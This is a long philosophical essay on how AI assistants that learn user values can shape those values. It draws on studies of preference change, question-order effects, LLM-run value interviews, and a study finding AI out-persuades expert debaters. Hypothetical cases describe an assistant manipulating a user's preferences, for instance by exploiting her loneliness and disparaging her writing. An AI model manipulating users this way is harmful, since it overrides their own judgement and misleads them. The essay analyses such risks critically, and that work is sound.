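Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. They use small invented examples, which prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real users. They also assume that the designer knows every self a person could become and how each action would change her. This strengthens their conclusion, because it means that the designer couldn't work out which self's scores to use by collecting more data about Ruth.

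### The self the assistant has not influenced

The ten days suggest a good reason for starting with Ruth's current preferences. Self B's score of 80 comes from someone the assistant created. It shows that the assistant can turn Ruth into someone who is pleased with gaming, but not that this was a good thing to do to her. Judging the assistant by that score would be like judging a restaurant by reviews that its owner can rewrite. Self A had her preferences before the assistant did anything, so her scores can be a check on the assistant.

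This reason answers part of the time version of the objection. It gives the designer a relevant difference between Ruth's present and later preferences, without assuming that she is wiser now or that gaming is a waste of time. It also matters more as assistants get better at changing people's minds, which they can already do in experiments.

However, the assistant's lack of influence doesn't single out tonight's Ruth. The assistant also had no influence on Ruth last March, or on the Ruth who would have existed next March if nobody had built it. There are practical reasons to prefer tonight's Ruth, such as her being available to answer questions, but they have nothing to do with the lack of influence.

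Ruth's preferences also stop being free of the assistant's influence soon after she starts using it. A year later, the assistant has partly shaped her current preferences, so learning them again may not help. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a man called Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would want to keep seeing them, and would say so if the system asked him again. The designer therefore has to choose between old preferences that the assistant hasn't influenced and new ones that it may have shaped. Even on the first night, Ruth's preferences aren't free of AI influence, because she has already spent years using a feed ranked by an algorithm.

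Preferences can also be bad without AI influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximised his initial preferences could encourage those patterns, even if he would soon have questioned them without the chatbot.

Scoring by the current self also doesn't guarantee that the assistant will leave the user unchanged. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he doesn't pursue it. His assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate living as a poet. An assistant that maximises Derek's initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there because his earlier self would have approved, even though each day as a poet scores −10 by his new preferences.

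The main problem is that initial reward would block changes that Ruth might be right to make. Suppose self B is a hospice volunteer instead of a gamer, with all the numbers unchanged. Self A gives a day of writing 5 and a day at the hospice 0, because she is afraid of illness and has never been inside a hospice. Self B gives them 2 and 8. Most people would be much less troubled by an assistant that encouraged this change, but initial reward still gives 50 to 0 against it. If Ruth began to move towards the hospice on her own, the assistant would have a reason to draw her back to writing. Carroll and colleagues found the same thing with Bob's example, where a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. The scores may therefore not contain the information that separates a good change from a bad one.

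### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) begins an argument about AI and changing values by defending the claim that people's values really do change. Her next premise is that some changes are legitimate and others are not. She distinguishes three kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Ammann's example | What it might look like for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Anna changes her mind about the moral status of animals and stops eating meat | She stops caring about novels and starts caring about a game |
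| Development | Bob values courage and comes to value compassion as well | She goes on writing and comes to value hospice work too |
| Refinement | Clara thought honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people | She decides that writing has to mean finishing things |

Ammann answers the objection that these people only discovered values they had all along by arguing that a change is genuine if it could have gone another way. For example, a child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may decide that only a strong state can keep the peace. She also argues that nobody starts life with a view on everything they will ever meet, so people have to form new values when they face something really new. If she is right, an assistant that kept Ruth's values exactly as they are tonight would leave her without values to guide her in such situations.

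Whether a change is legitimate seems to depend on how it came about. The kind of change doesn't settle the question, because Anna might have replaced her values after hearing a good argument or because someone frightened her for months, and the same goes for development and refinement. Perhaps a friend showed Ruth the game, and she played it for a few weekends, noticed how it changed her evenings, and decided she liked that. Or perhaps the assistant noticed that she was lonely, timed the invitations for her worst nights, and told her that her draft was no good. Both histories lead to self B and the same 80 points.

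*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies a similar distinction to people whose moral judgements differ from one occasion to the next. If someone's later answers reflect better-formed preferences, a designer should follow the change, for example by giving more weight to recent answers. If the person no longer considers all the information in front of them, there is a case for ignoring the change. If the variation is random, the designer should use methods that tolerate noise. To choose among these responses, the designer has to know why the answers changed, and a record of the answers may not show that.

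One kind of change looks legitimate even to the earlier self. Ammann draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which people work towards a value they can't yet fully appreciate. Someone may want to enjoy fine cooking before they can taste what is good about it. Similarly, Ruth might find the hospice frightening but suspect that the volunteers understand something she doesn't, and ask the assistant to find her a Saturday shift. Self A still gives a day there 0, but she wants to become someone who would score it differently.

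Ruth's current preferences can therefore include a wish to change, and an assistant that respected this wish wouldn't have to block her growth. The ten-day example leaves out such a wish because self A scores only days. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their model, which can't directly express a person's preferences about moving from one set of preferences to another. They suggest adding such preferences to the model.

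Aspiration doesn't cover changes that people never sought. Anna may not have wanted to think about animals until somebody made her. A ban on the assistant starting arguments, like the one Ruth might ask for in Dai's scheme, would prevent such changes. A more reasonable rule might let the assistant tell the user that an argument exists and who disagrees with it, then let the user decide whether to hear more.

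Any such rule reflects somebody's views, and Ruth's own views about fair persuasion may change too, though perhaps less than her views about how to spend an evening. The writer, the gamer and the volunteer could all agree that the assistant shouldn't lie about her draft or take advantage of her loneliness. If they all reject a method of influence, the designer can rule it out without deciding which of them should have the final say.

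### Endorsement at the end

Kanwal and Tran don't think an assistant can avoid influencing its users, so they propose to limit how it does so. Their assistant tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, and has to stay within five constraints. One of these is reflective endorsement, which depends on the person's last preference state, $\theta_T$. If $\tau$ is the whole course of events up to time $T$, and $D$ measures how dissatisfied the person is when she looks back on it, then the assistant must ensure that

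$$D(\tau;\, \theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designer will tolerate.

At the end of the ten days, self A is content to have written and self B is content to have played, so both lives satisfy this constraint. It rules out any course of events that Ruth would end up resenting, such as Derek's life as a poet, but it gives no reason to leave her alone rather than turn her into a contented gamer.

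Pettigrew describes the same weakness in a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for "nudges", which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. On their test, a nudge is acceptable if people would judge afterwards that it had made them better off. Pettigrew's example is Deborah, who has a virus that would very probably give any child she conceived now an aggressive cancer at about age forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will love the child, won't wish for a different one, and so will be glad she didn't wait. But that later gladness doesn't give her a reason to conceive now.

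The choice of $T$ matters as well. Ruth might be delighted with the game on the tenth day and sick of it by the hundredth, so the same conduct by the assistant would pass on one date and fail on the other. Kanwal and Tran recognise this, and mention that a designer could ask for endorsement over a period or give later regret less weight. Somebody would then have to choose the length of the period or the discount rate.

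If endorsement were the only constraint, it would move the arbitrary choice from the start of the process to the end. It would also make the choice worse, because the assistant has had the most time to influence Ruth's last self. Kanwal and Tran's other constraints are partly meant to prevent this. The assistant shouldn't increase the conflict between a person's short-term wants and her deeper commitments, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

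They also limit how far the assistant may move a person's preferences from where some baseline, such as minimal intervention, would have taken them. For education, the baseline might be a human tutor. We can measure the distance between Ruth's two selves by adding the differences between their scores. Self A's scores are 5 and 0 and self B's are 2 and 8, so the distance is $3 + 8 = 11$ on each day, or 110 over ten days. With a limit of 100 on the total, the assistant couldn't turn her into a gamer. It also couldn't help her become a hospice volunteer, even if she had asked it to, because the numbers are the same. Kanwal and Tran add a cap on the distance from the baseline on any day. They describe it as a limit on the speed of change, but a change of this size could break it even if it took years.

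Ruth's last self can reject what happened, but this limit on how far the assistant may change her depends on her current self, because the baseline starts with Ruth as she is when the assistant arrives. Kanwal and Tran's proposal therefore doesn't leave the choice entirely to her last self. The designer still has to pick the baseline, the limits and the date, and Kanwal and Tran accept that the problem has no definite answer until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

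A simpler arrangement would let the assistant bring about a large change only if Ruth approved of it beforehand, knowing how it would happen, and could expect to endorse it later. That would rule out the game, which self A doesn't want, and allow the Saturday shift, which she asked for. But it wouldn't protect Pettigrew's second man, who wants to adopt and would be glad afterwards that he had, although his life would seem much worse to him. To protect him, an assistant would need to know how much each self values its life and be able to compare scores from before and after the change.

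## Experiments on asking people what they value

An assistant that seeks Ruth's approval before any large change has to ask her what she wants, and asking may change her answer. The path version of the arbitrariness objection therefore applies to the order of questions as well as the order of arguments. Armstrong's one-step questions and Gloor's hope that order would rarely matter much both relied on guesses about how people respond, which researchers can test.

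### The order of the questions

Moral philosophers ought to be hard to sway in this way, since they think about moral questions for a living. Some philosophers dismissed early experiments on lay people with this argument, the "expertise defence" described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order in which people see a pair of moral cases affects their judgments. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, someone can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. People who see Switch first tend to accept it and then condemn Push, whereas people who see Push first more often judge the two acts alike.

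The order of the scenarios affected philosophers' judgments as much as anyone else's. Schwitzgebel reported in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (2011) that 54% of philosophers judged the acts equivalent in one order and 73% in the other. Among those with doctorates who worked on ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%. If the people who saw each order were otherwise similar, the order determined the answer for at least 19 philosophers in every 100. Results were similar for other pairs, including a drunk driver who hits a tree or a girl, and snatching away a drowning person's life vest or failing to offer one.

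The order of the cases also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which says roughly that harming someone as a side effect can be permissible when harming them as a means would be wrong. This matters more for value learning than the verdicts on trolley cases do, because a designer who starts from reflective preferences expects a person's principles to be steadier than their reactions to particular cases. Here the principles seem to have shifted to fit the reactions.

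Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether anything would reduce the effects of the order and wording of cases on people's judgments. They recruited hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group from other fields. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on the issue, or said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

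A system therefore can't rely on Ruth to say which of her views are settled. The participants who thought their opinions were stable had something like the confidence that Frankfurt considered a good reason to stop questioning a desire, but their answers were still swayed. Still, a wait in the middle of a survey is a weak form of reflection, and none of the participants was deciding how to live.

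### A number at the start

Sometimes a designer needs a number from Ruth, such as how much less she would like to care about dessert. In the 2003 experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cited, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high digits offered more, up to about three times as much for some products. But nearly all the students offered more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and his colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness, because an irrelevant number affected the general level of the prices while the differences between prices made sense.

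Suppose an assistant asks Ruth whether she would give up five hours a week to write, and then how many hours a week she would give to a short story and to a novel. She says four for the story and eight for the novel. If the assistant had first asked about twenty hours, she might have said ten and twenty (these numbers are invented). Both pairs give the novel twice as much time, so a system that checked her answers for consistency would accept either. But the second would take up most of her free evenings.

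Later experiments found weaker effects. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very little anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect. The 2003 results are therefore a poor guide to how much an irrelevant number would change Ruth's answers. But they still show why consistent answers are weak evidence that people had a preference before they were asked.

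### Priorities that last for years

Surveys that follow the same people for years are more reassuring. Many use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of broad values, such as security, achievement and care for others. Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed adults in New Zealand for three years and reported in 2016 that people's positions relative to one another on these values largely held, so that those who cared more than most about security at the start, for example, usually still did at the end. Michele Vecchione and colleagues followed young Italian adults for eight years and found considerable stability alongside gradual change.

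These results are limited as evidence about one person. If everyone came to care less about achievement by the same amount, their relative places would stay the same even though each person had changed. People also answered much the same questions each time, so the surveys can't show whether different questions would have produced different priorities.

Even so, lasting priorities are compatible with order effects. Suppose that Ruth's long-standing values give an option net support $s$, and that the order or wording of a question adds a temporary push $c$. She accepts the option if

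$$s + c > 0$$

If $s$ is 50, a push of 5 in either direction doesn't change Ruth's choice, but if $s$ is 2, a push of 5 against the option makes her reject it. Ruth would refuse to torture a cat whatever anyone asked her beforehand, but her choice between writing novels and restoring peat bogs may be close enough for an essay or a badly placed question to determine it.

People often have only weakly settled views on unfamiliar questions because they haven't worked out how their values apply. But familiarity doesn't seem to be enough to make their views stable, since people who already knew the trolley problem were just as easy to sway. Their judgments about it may remain easy to change because the strong considerations on each side nearly balance.

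On this account, Gloor's hope is reasonable for the things a person cares about most. It is less so for close decisions, which can still have large consequences, as when Ruth chooses what to do for the next forty years. A cautious system could ask her the questions in several orders, rely on the answers that stay the same, and leave the others for her to decide.

### Questions chosen from earlier answers

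Asking every question in several orders takes a lot of a person's time, and designers usually want to ask fewer questions. Many use active learning, in which the system picks the question likely to be most informative given the answers so far. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that this method assumes preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of the questions.

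One example is a survey about who should receive a donated kidney. Each question describes two patients by features such as how many years of life they would gain, how long they have waited, and how many elderly relatives depend on them. Someone may answer the first few questions before realising that she cares about the relatives.

Keswani and colleagues simulated people like her, whose preferences settle only after some number of answers. Depending on the simulation, the person simplified her rule to save effort, made it more complicated, or replaced it. When the patients had few features, one common form of active learning recovered quickly and beat asking questions at random. When there were many features and the preferences changed drastically, active learning did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because it had chosen its later questions based on answers that no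 longer applied.

The people in these simulations changed for reasons unrelated to the system. A real interviewer might also strengthen Ruth's first answer by following up on it. If she mentioned the novel first, the next ten questions would be about writing, and by the end she might have persuaded herself that she values it.

### Interviews about what matters

A language model can talk with people about their values instead of asking them to choose between two patients. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe an early and fairly large trial of this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, a representative sample by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three messages that a chatbot might receive, and GPT-4 asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply. The messages came from a Christian girl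 considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons that rioters carried on 6 January 2021.

The interviewer counted something as a value if a person attends to it when making a choice and sees attending to it as part of living well. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only looking for quiet reflects a value. If a participant offered a slogan, the interviewer asked about a time when they had lived by the value behind it, or about someone they admired. It then wrote a "values card" listing what the participant attended to, which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including people who began with "Abortion is murder".

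If Ruth said that she ought to write more, this interviewer would probably ask about an evening when the writing went well and what she was paying attention to. Her card might mention sentences that surprise her and the chance to describe her town as it is. An assistant would learn more from that than from the word "writing", and might infer that she could get what she values from keeping a diary.

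In the next stage, GPT-4 wrote stories in which someone moved from living by one card to living by another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a value wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the new value makes clear what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. The researchers used these judgements to link the cards into a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links. They then ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to links from highly ranked values.

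Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. About 89% felt well represented, and the same share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values.

These figures are hard to interpret as evidence that the interviewer found values participants already held. Participants also said they finished with a better idea of what was important to them. We would expect this if the interview uncovered an existing value, but also if GPT-4 offered them an attractive description of themselves and they adopted it.

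The format also contains a mistake model, because it treats slogans, rules and goals as poor expressions of something deeper. Klingefjord and colleagues compare the rule of following a religious leader's word with a value card about helping someone find wiser and more experienced people in their life. A believer might approve of the card but feel that it leaves out obedience, the point of the rule. If Ruth simply wants to finish a book, the format may also leave out part of what she wants.

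Another problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases. People who read about a strict father learning patience may well agree that he became wiser, but they might also agree if an equally good story showed an indulgent father learning to be firm. Giving each story to half the participants would show how much of the agreement was due to the way the stories were written.

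### Predicting people after a dialogue

In a smaller project, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law checked whether a model built from a dialogue could predict a person's later judgements, which is a stricter test than whether people were satisfied. They showed 21 people at the University of Waterloo short scenes in which four agents moved around a grid of orchards, picking apples and collecting rubbish, and asked whether one of the agents was behaving respectfully.

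After each participant had commented on a few scenes, a language model, GPT-3.5, guessed which features they were using and suggested others. Participants explained which features mattered and could revise their comments, and seven did. The system then asked about the scene it was least sure of. Finally, the participants labelled 50 scenes, and the researchers compared the system's predictions with some of those labels.

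The dialogue model averaged 68% on a measure that corrects for one label being more common than the other. A similar model that had the participants' comments but no reflective dialogue averaged 59%. In a second study, nine people judged whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The dialogue model scored 65% and the comparison model 53%, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Ordinary neural networks did better, at 79%, after learning from 30 labelled examples per person.

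People meant very different things by respect. They used twelve features in total, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard or picked up rubbish before taking apples, and only one pair of participants used the same set. For the orchard scenes, a single model trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance. This is a good reason to ask each person separately.

But the participants labelled the scenes after the dialogue, and in interviews several said that the system's suggestions had made them revise their idea of respect. For example, a woman might begin by thinking that respect means staying in one's own orchard, then decide, when the system asks, that picking up rubbish matters too. She would then label the scenes by her new standard, and the system would predict her labels well partly because it had suggested that standard. The higher accuracy could therefore come from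 finding the participants' views, changing them, or both. If the participants had also labelled scenes before the dialogue, the researchers could have measured how much it changed their views.

Neither project tested whether a different interviewer would have drawn out different values, since GPT-4 conducted all the interviews in one and GPT-3.5 all the dialogues in the other. Popowski and colleagues' trial of social media feeds came closer by comparing an interview with written guidance, but it measured which feed people preferred afterwards.

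Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by interviewing people twice, a month apart, and randomly assigning half of them to a different interviewer the second time. Suppose 80% of the values on people's cards stay the same when the interviewer stays the same. If 78% stay the same with a new interviewer, the choice of interviewer hardly matters. If only 50% do, much of what the system learns depends on which company's model is used as the interviewer, and a designer who claims to start from Ruth's own reflective preferences is partly starting from the model's.

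### An interviewer that can argue

The interviewers in these trials were not instructed to persuade anyone. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured what happens when a model is. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

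| Persuader | Average shift beyond the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, had paid time for research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. No individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI systems' average. In the fourth experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, although each person had only £1 to give.

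The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they gave. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, this number closely tracked how persuasive each group was. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people, who could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up and felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

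Most of the change was temporary. Among 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These results concern political opinions, and Ruth's wish to write may be much harder to change than her view on a tax. Participants were also paid to stay in a conversation with a stranger, and the AI systems were told to persuade them, so the results show what a model can do under that instruction rather than what an interviewer does by default. But the AI systems had a larger advantage with people who knew less about the issue, and Ruth knows very little about botany.

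Suppose Ruth rates her preference for writing over peat bogs at 55 out of 100. If the average results applied to her, her rating would fall to 42 after an assistant argued for the bogs, then rise to 53 ten months later. If the assistant enrolled her on a three-year botany course the evening of the argument, it would be acting on a change of opinion that would mostly fade.

A system that both asks people what they value and presents arguments to them should therefore record their views before it argues, and ask again weeks or months later before it does anything hard to reverse. A separate system could do the asking, so that the system presenting the arguments doesn't also report whether they changed anyone's mind. Having the assistant write more slowly and briefly would help less than one might expect. At human speed, the AI systems were still about as persuasive as coached championship debaters,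 and few people would want an interviewer that persuasive to ask about their values.

### The Anchoring Problem

An assistant that people use for years can't entirely avoid arguing, because it sometimes has to question what they tell it. The philosopher Benjamin Lang's *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) considers personalised advisors that help people live better by their own standards. The advisor he describes keeps two models of the user, one of who they are and one of who they want to become, and gives whatever advice it predicts will narrow the gap.

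A user may reject the advice and say that the model of their aspirations is wrong. The advisor can then "drop anchor" and stick to the values the user started with, which may mean missing a real change, or "chase the horizon" and accept whatever the user now says, which may mean helping them excuse a lapse. Lang calls this choice the Anchoring Problem. Ruth's assistant faced it in March, when she asked for the feed back after telling the assistant in October to keep it closed.

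Lang gives three possible explanations for why a user might disown an aspiration. The advisor may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed, or she may still hold the value and deny it because living up to it is hard. If Ruth says she *never* wanted the feed closed, that suggests a misunderstanding, while saying she *no longer* wants it closed suggests a change. Either statement could also be an excuse, which can be hard to tell from a sincere change of mind.

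His solution is "co-reasoning". The assistant asks Ruth what has changed and how she feels about the old rule, tells her about any pattern it has noticed, and explains any doubts. Guilt would be some evidence of a lapse, while feeling that the rule belongs to someone else would be some evidence of a real change. A sudden, large and unexplained change needs more support than a small one with an obvious cause. The assistant can't overrule or coerce her, but it can decline to update its model until she gives a reason. If Ruth explains that she has made friends on the feed and sleeps well, the assistant should accept this and drop the rule.

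This resembles what a good friend would do, and it avoids treating either October or March as automatically right. It also depends on a theory of how values change, which the user can't choose for herself. Lang concludes that letting users personalise this theory too would be self-defeating, because an assistant that accepted a user's new theory would give up the authority it relied on to accept it. The designer therefore has to choose the theory, just as Yudkowsky's programmers had to choose the first definition of wisdom.

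Co-reasoning works best if the two sides argue about equally well, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that they won't. If an assistant can out-argue world-champion debaters, Ruth's failure to justify her change of mind isn't good evidence that the change is an excuse. The rule about reasons may also favour the wrong changes. If the assistant talked Ruth into botany, she would have a long list of reasons because it had just supplied them, but she might have none to give if she slowly lost interest in novels over a winter. Lang accepts that people sometimes can't explain such changes, and would then have the assistant wait for more information before updating its models. For something as easy to reverse as opening a feed, it would be better for the assistant to do what Ruth asks while it waits.

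Lang recognises that an advisor may shape the values it is trying to describe, which he calls the Interference Problem. People may believe what a machine tells them about themselves and then change to match it. He suggests letting users choose how much influence to allow, with a cautious default for those who have no strong view. His cautious advisor would keep to formal text and to factual claims worded as neutrally as possible. But Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI systems to persuade by providing information, and the systems that made the most factual claims persuaded people most. A cautious default would therefore also have to limit how many facts the assistant gives Ruth at once, and somebody would have to decide which facts she hears first.

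## Consistent goals with a doubtful origin

Suppose a man would want the same things whoever interviewed him and whichever arguments he heard first, and none of his wants conflicted. The path version of the arbitrariness objection wouldn't apply to him. The origin version still would, because he might have his goals only through an accident of birth or upbringing, and holding them consistently wouldn't make them any better. Philosophers have invented several people like this to test whether a goal can be wrong even when it fits everything else its owner wants.

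### An emperor without contradictions

Allan Gibbard introduced the "ideally coherent Caligula" in *Morality as consistency in living* (1999). This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows exactly what his victims feel, and his goal doesn't rest on any false belief or frustrate any of his other wishes. Gibbard was responding to lectures by Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Immanuel Kant, who argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value the humanity in other people as well as in themselves. If she is right, Caligula has contradicted himself, and a system could correct him by pointing out the contradiction. Gibbard doubted that consistency alone requires people to value the humanity in others.

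A value learner that starts from current reflective preferences would help Caligula be cruel. He is wholehearted about cruelty in Frankfurt's sense and values it in Watson's. If a system following Dai's two-stage scheme asked him how he wanted to live, he might ask for a dungeon where he could torture people. Extrapolating his wishes wouldn't change this, because he is making no mistake that more knowledge would correct.

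Armstrong would deal with an evil person at the later stage, when different people's utility functions are combined. This would usually work, because Caligula's victims have preferences too and there are more of them. But their preferences would only outweigh his, which doesn't show that anything is wrong with his goal. In a city of fifty Caligulas and one victim, the same method could favour the fifty.

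### The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

Outvoting does not help with a man Parfit describes in *Reasons and Persons*, because he harms only himself. He cares about his own pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt as much as any other and that he will feel it himself.

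Suppose he needs a tooth out and on Monday asks his assistant to book the appointment. Tuesday's dentist would cause him 9 units of suffering and Wednesday's would cause him 2. He counts Tuesday's pain as zero, so he asks for Tuesday, and a system that starts from his current preferences books it.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what happens to him on the day. The philosopher Sharon Street distinguished two possibilities in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, and Chappell added a third in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

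| Version | What Tuesday is like for him | What he thinks of the booking on the day |
|---|---|---|
| His preferences change at midnight | He suffers as anyone would | He regrets it |
| His whole psychology changes on Tuesdays | He feels the pain but is detached from it, like a monk on hot coals | He doesn't mind |
| He is the same every day, but has a preference about "Tuesday" as such | The pain can be as bad as on any other day | He still thinks that pain on a Tuesday doesn't matter |

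In the first version, an assistant that always followed the man's latest wish would never get his tooth pulled. On Tuesday morning he would dread the pain and ask for another date. He still wouldn't care about pain on the following Tuesday, so he would choose that day, and postpone again a week later. Street describes the man's earlier and later selves as being at war, and an assistant that held him to the booking he made on Monday would be siding with the earlier self.

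This is a problem about time, and Pettigrew's weights could settle it. If the Tuesday self gets a share $v$ of the weight and the Monday self gets the rest, the weighted disutility is $9v$ for surgery on Tuesday and 2 for surgery on Wednesday. Wednesday is better as long as $v$ is above two ninths (about 22%). The assistant can therefore book Wednesday without deciding that the Monday self's preference is irrational, provided that it gives the Tuesday self that modest weight.

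Street calls the man in the second version Indy, and suggests that some bizarre evolutionary history might have produced him. His indifference doesn't depend on knowing the date. In a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. Indy is sensible to schedule painful events for Tuesdays, because he suffers less that way. But Chappell objects that Indy then seems to care about suffering, like most people, and not about Tuesdays at all.

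Chappell proposes a choice to test whether Indy is really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. A machine could give him the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday so that he couldn't detach himself, or it could give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable. A value learner that had seen only Indy's dental appointments couldn't distinguish these two possibilities, so it would have to ask him something like Chappell's question before treating Tuesdays differently in his utility function.

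The man in the third version chooses the intense suffering, and would do so after any amount of thought. Chappell considers him just as irrational. This is the version that raises the same difficulty as Caligula, because a system based only on the man's goals has no reason to book Wednesday.

### Mistaken goals or different ones

Parfit was a moral realist who thought that some claims about what people have reason to do are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Kantymir (2016), in *Varieties of Objectivity*, illustrates this view with smoking, which everyone has a reason to avoid because it causes cancer, even someone who doesn't care about living long. In the same way, the agony of Tuesday's dentist appointment is a reason to choose Wednesday, and the suffering of Caligula's victims is a reason for him to stop. On this view, both men's goals are mistaken, so a system that learned them perfectly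 would learn mistaken goals.

Street is a constructivist. Constructivists think there are truths about what people should do, but that these depend on what people would agree to or endorse under specified conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains. In Street's version, a judgement about what someone should do is correct if it survives scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements, which have to survive scrutiny in turn. So if Ruth has a fever and thinks that nobody should work when ill, she could be wrong to think that she should write every night. But we can't call her whole set of values wrong, because there is no standard outside everyone's standpoint to judge it by. The same applies to Caligula's values, so on this view he really does have reason to torture people.

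Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues for giving up realism. If one of the first two creatures capable of valuing anything valued its own survival and the other valued its own destruction, only the one that valued survival would be likely to leave descendants. If humans had evolved to live more like social insects, they might care far more about the whole community than about their own survival. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, and a realist has to explain how this influence relates to the independent moral truth.

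If evolution's influence on our values has no relation to the truth about what is valuable, human values are probably far from that truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might get us there, but only by luck. A realist can instead reply that evolution led people towards the truth because knowing it helped them survive. Street thinks this is poor science. Parents who believed they should look after their children left more descendants because the belief led them to do so, and saying that the belief was also true explains nothing more.

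Each side has to accept something uncomfortable. A realist designer can say that Caligula is mistaken, but needs a way to recognise moral truths. Parfit relied on intuition, and believed anyone who thinks about it can see that torturing children for fun is wrong. But the designer's intuitions also have an evolutionary history. If Street is right about that history, a designer who overrides the man who wants his dentist appointment on Tuesday is replacing one inherited preference with another.

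A constructivist has to accept that Caligula isn't making a mistake, and can't expect to argue him out of torture. But other people have their own reasons to protect his victims, and a constructivist designer can build a system that refuses to serve him. The designer just can't claim that Caligula himself has most reason to want the refusal. Kantymir objects that personal values can't give moral claims the authority people take them to have. When someone condemns cruelty, they usually mean that the cruel person has a reason to stop, whatever that person cares about.

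Both views allow designers to stop Caligula, but they differ on the third Tuesday man. A realist would have the assistant book Wednesday for his own good, against his considered wishes. A constructivist would say that he has no reason to want the Wednesday booking, although the designer might still refuse to arrange an agonising afternoon for anyone. I would trust the realist verdict more readily if we had ever met such a man. People who seem indifferent to their own future suffering usually turn out to be more like one of the other two, so an assistant should look for that explanation before it decides that it has found an irrational goal or a strange but legitimate one.

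### Coherence without credibility

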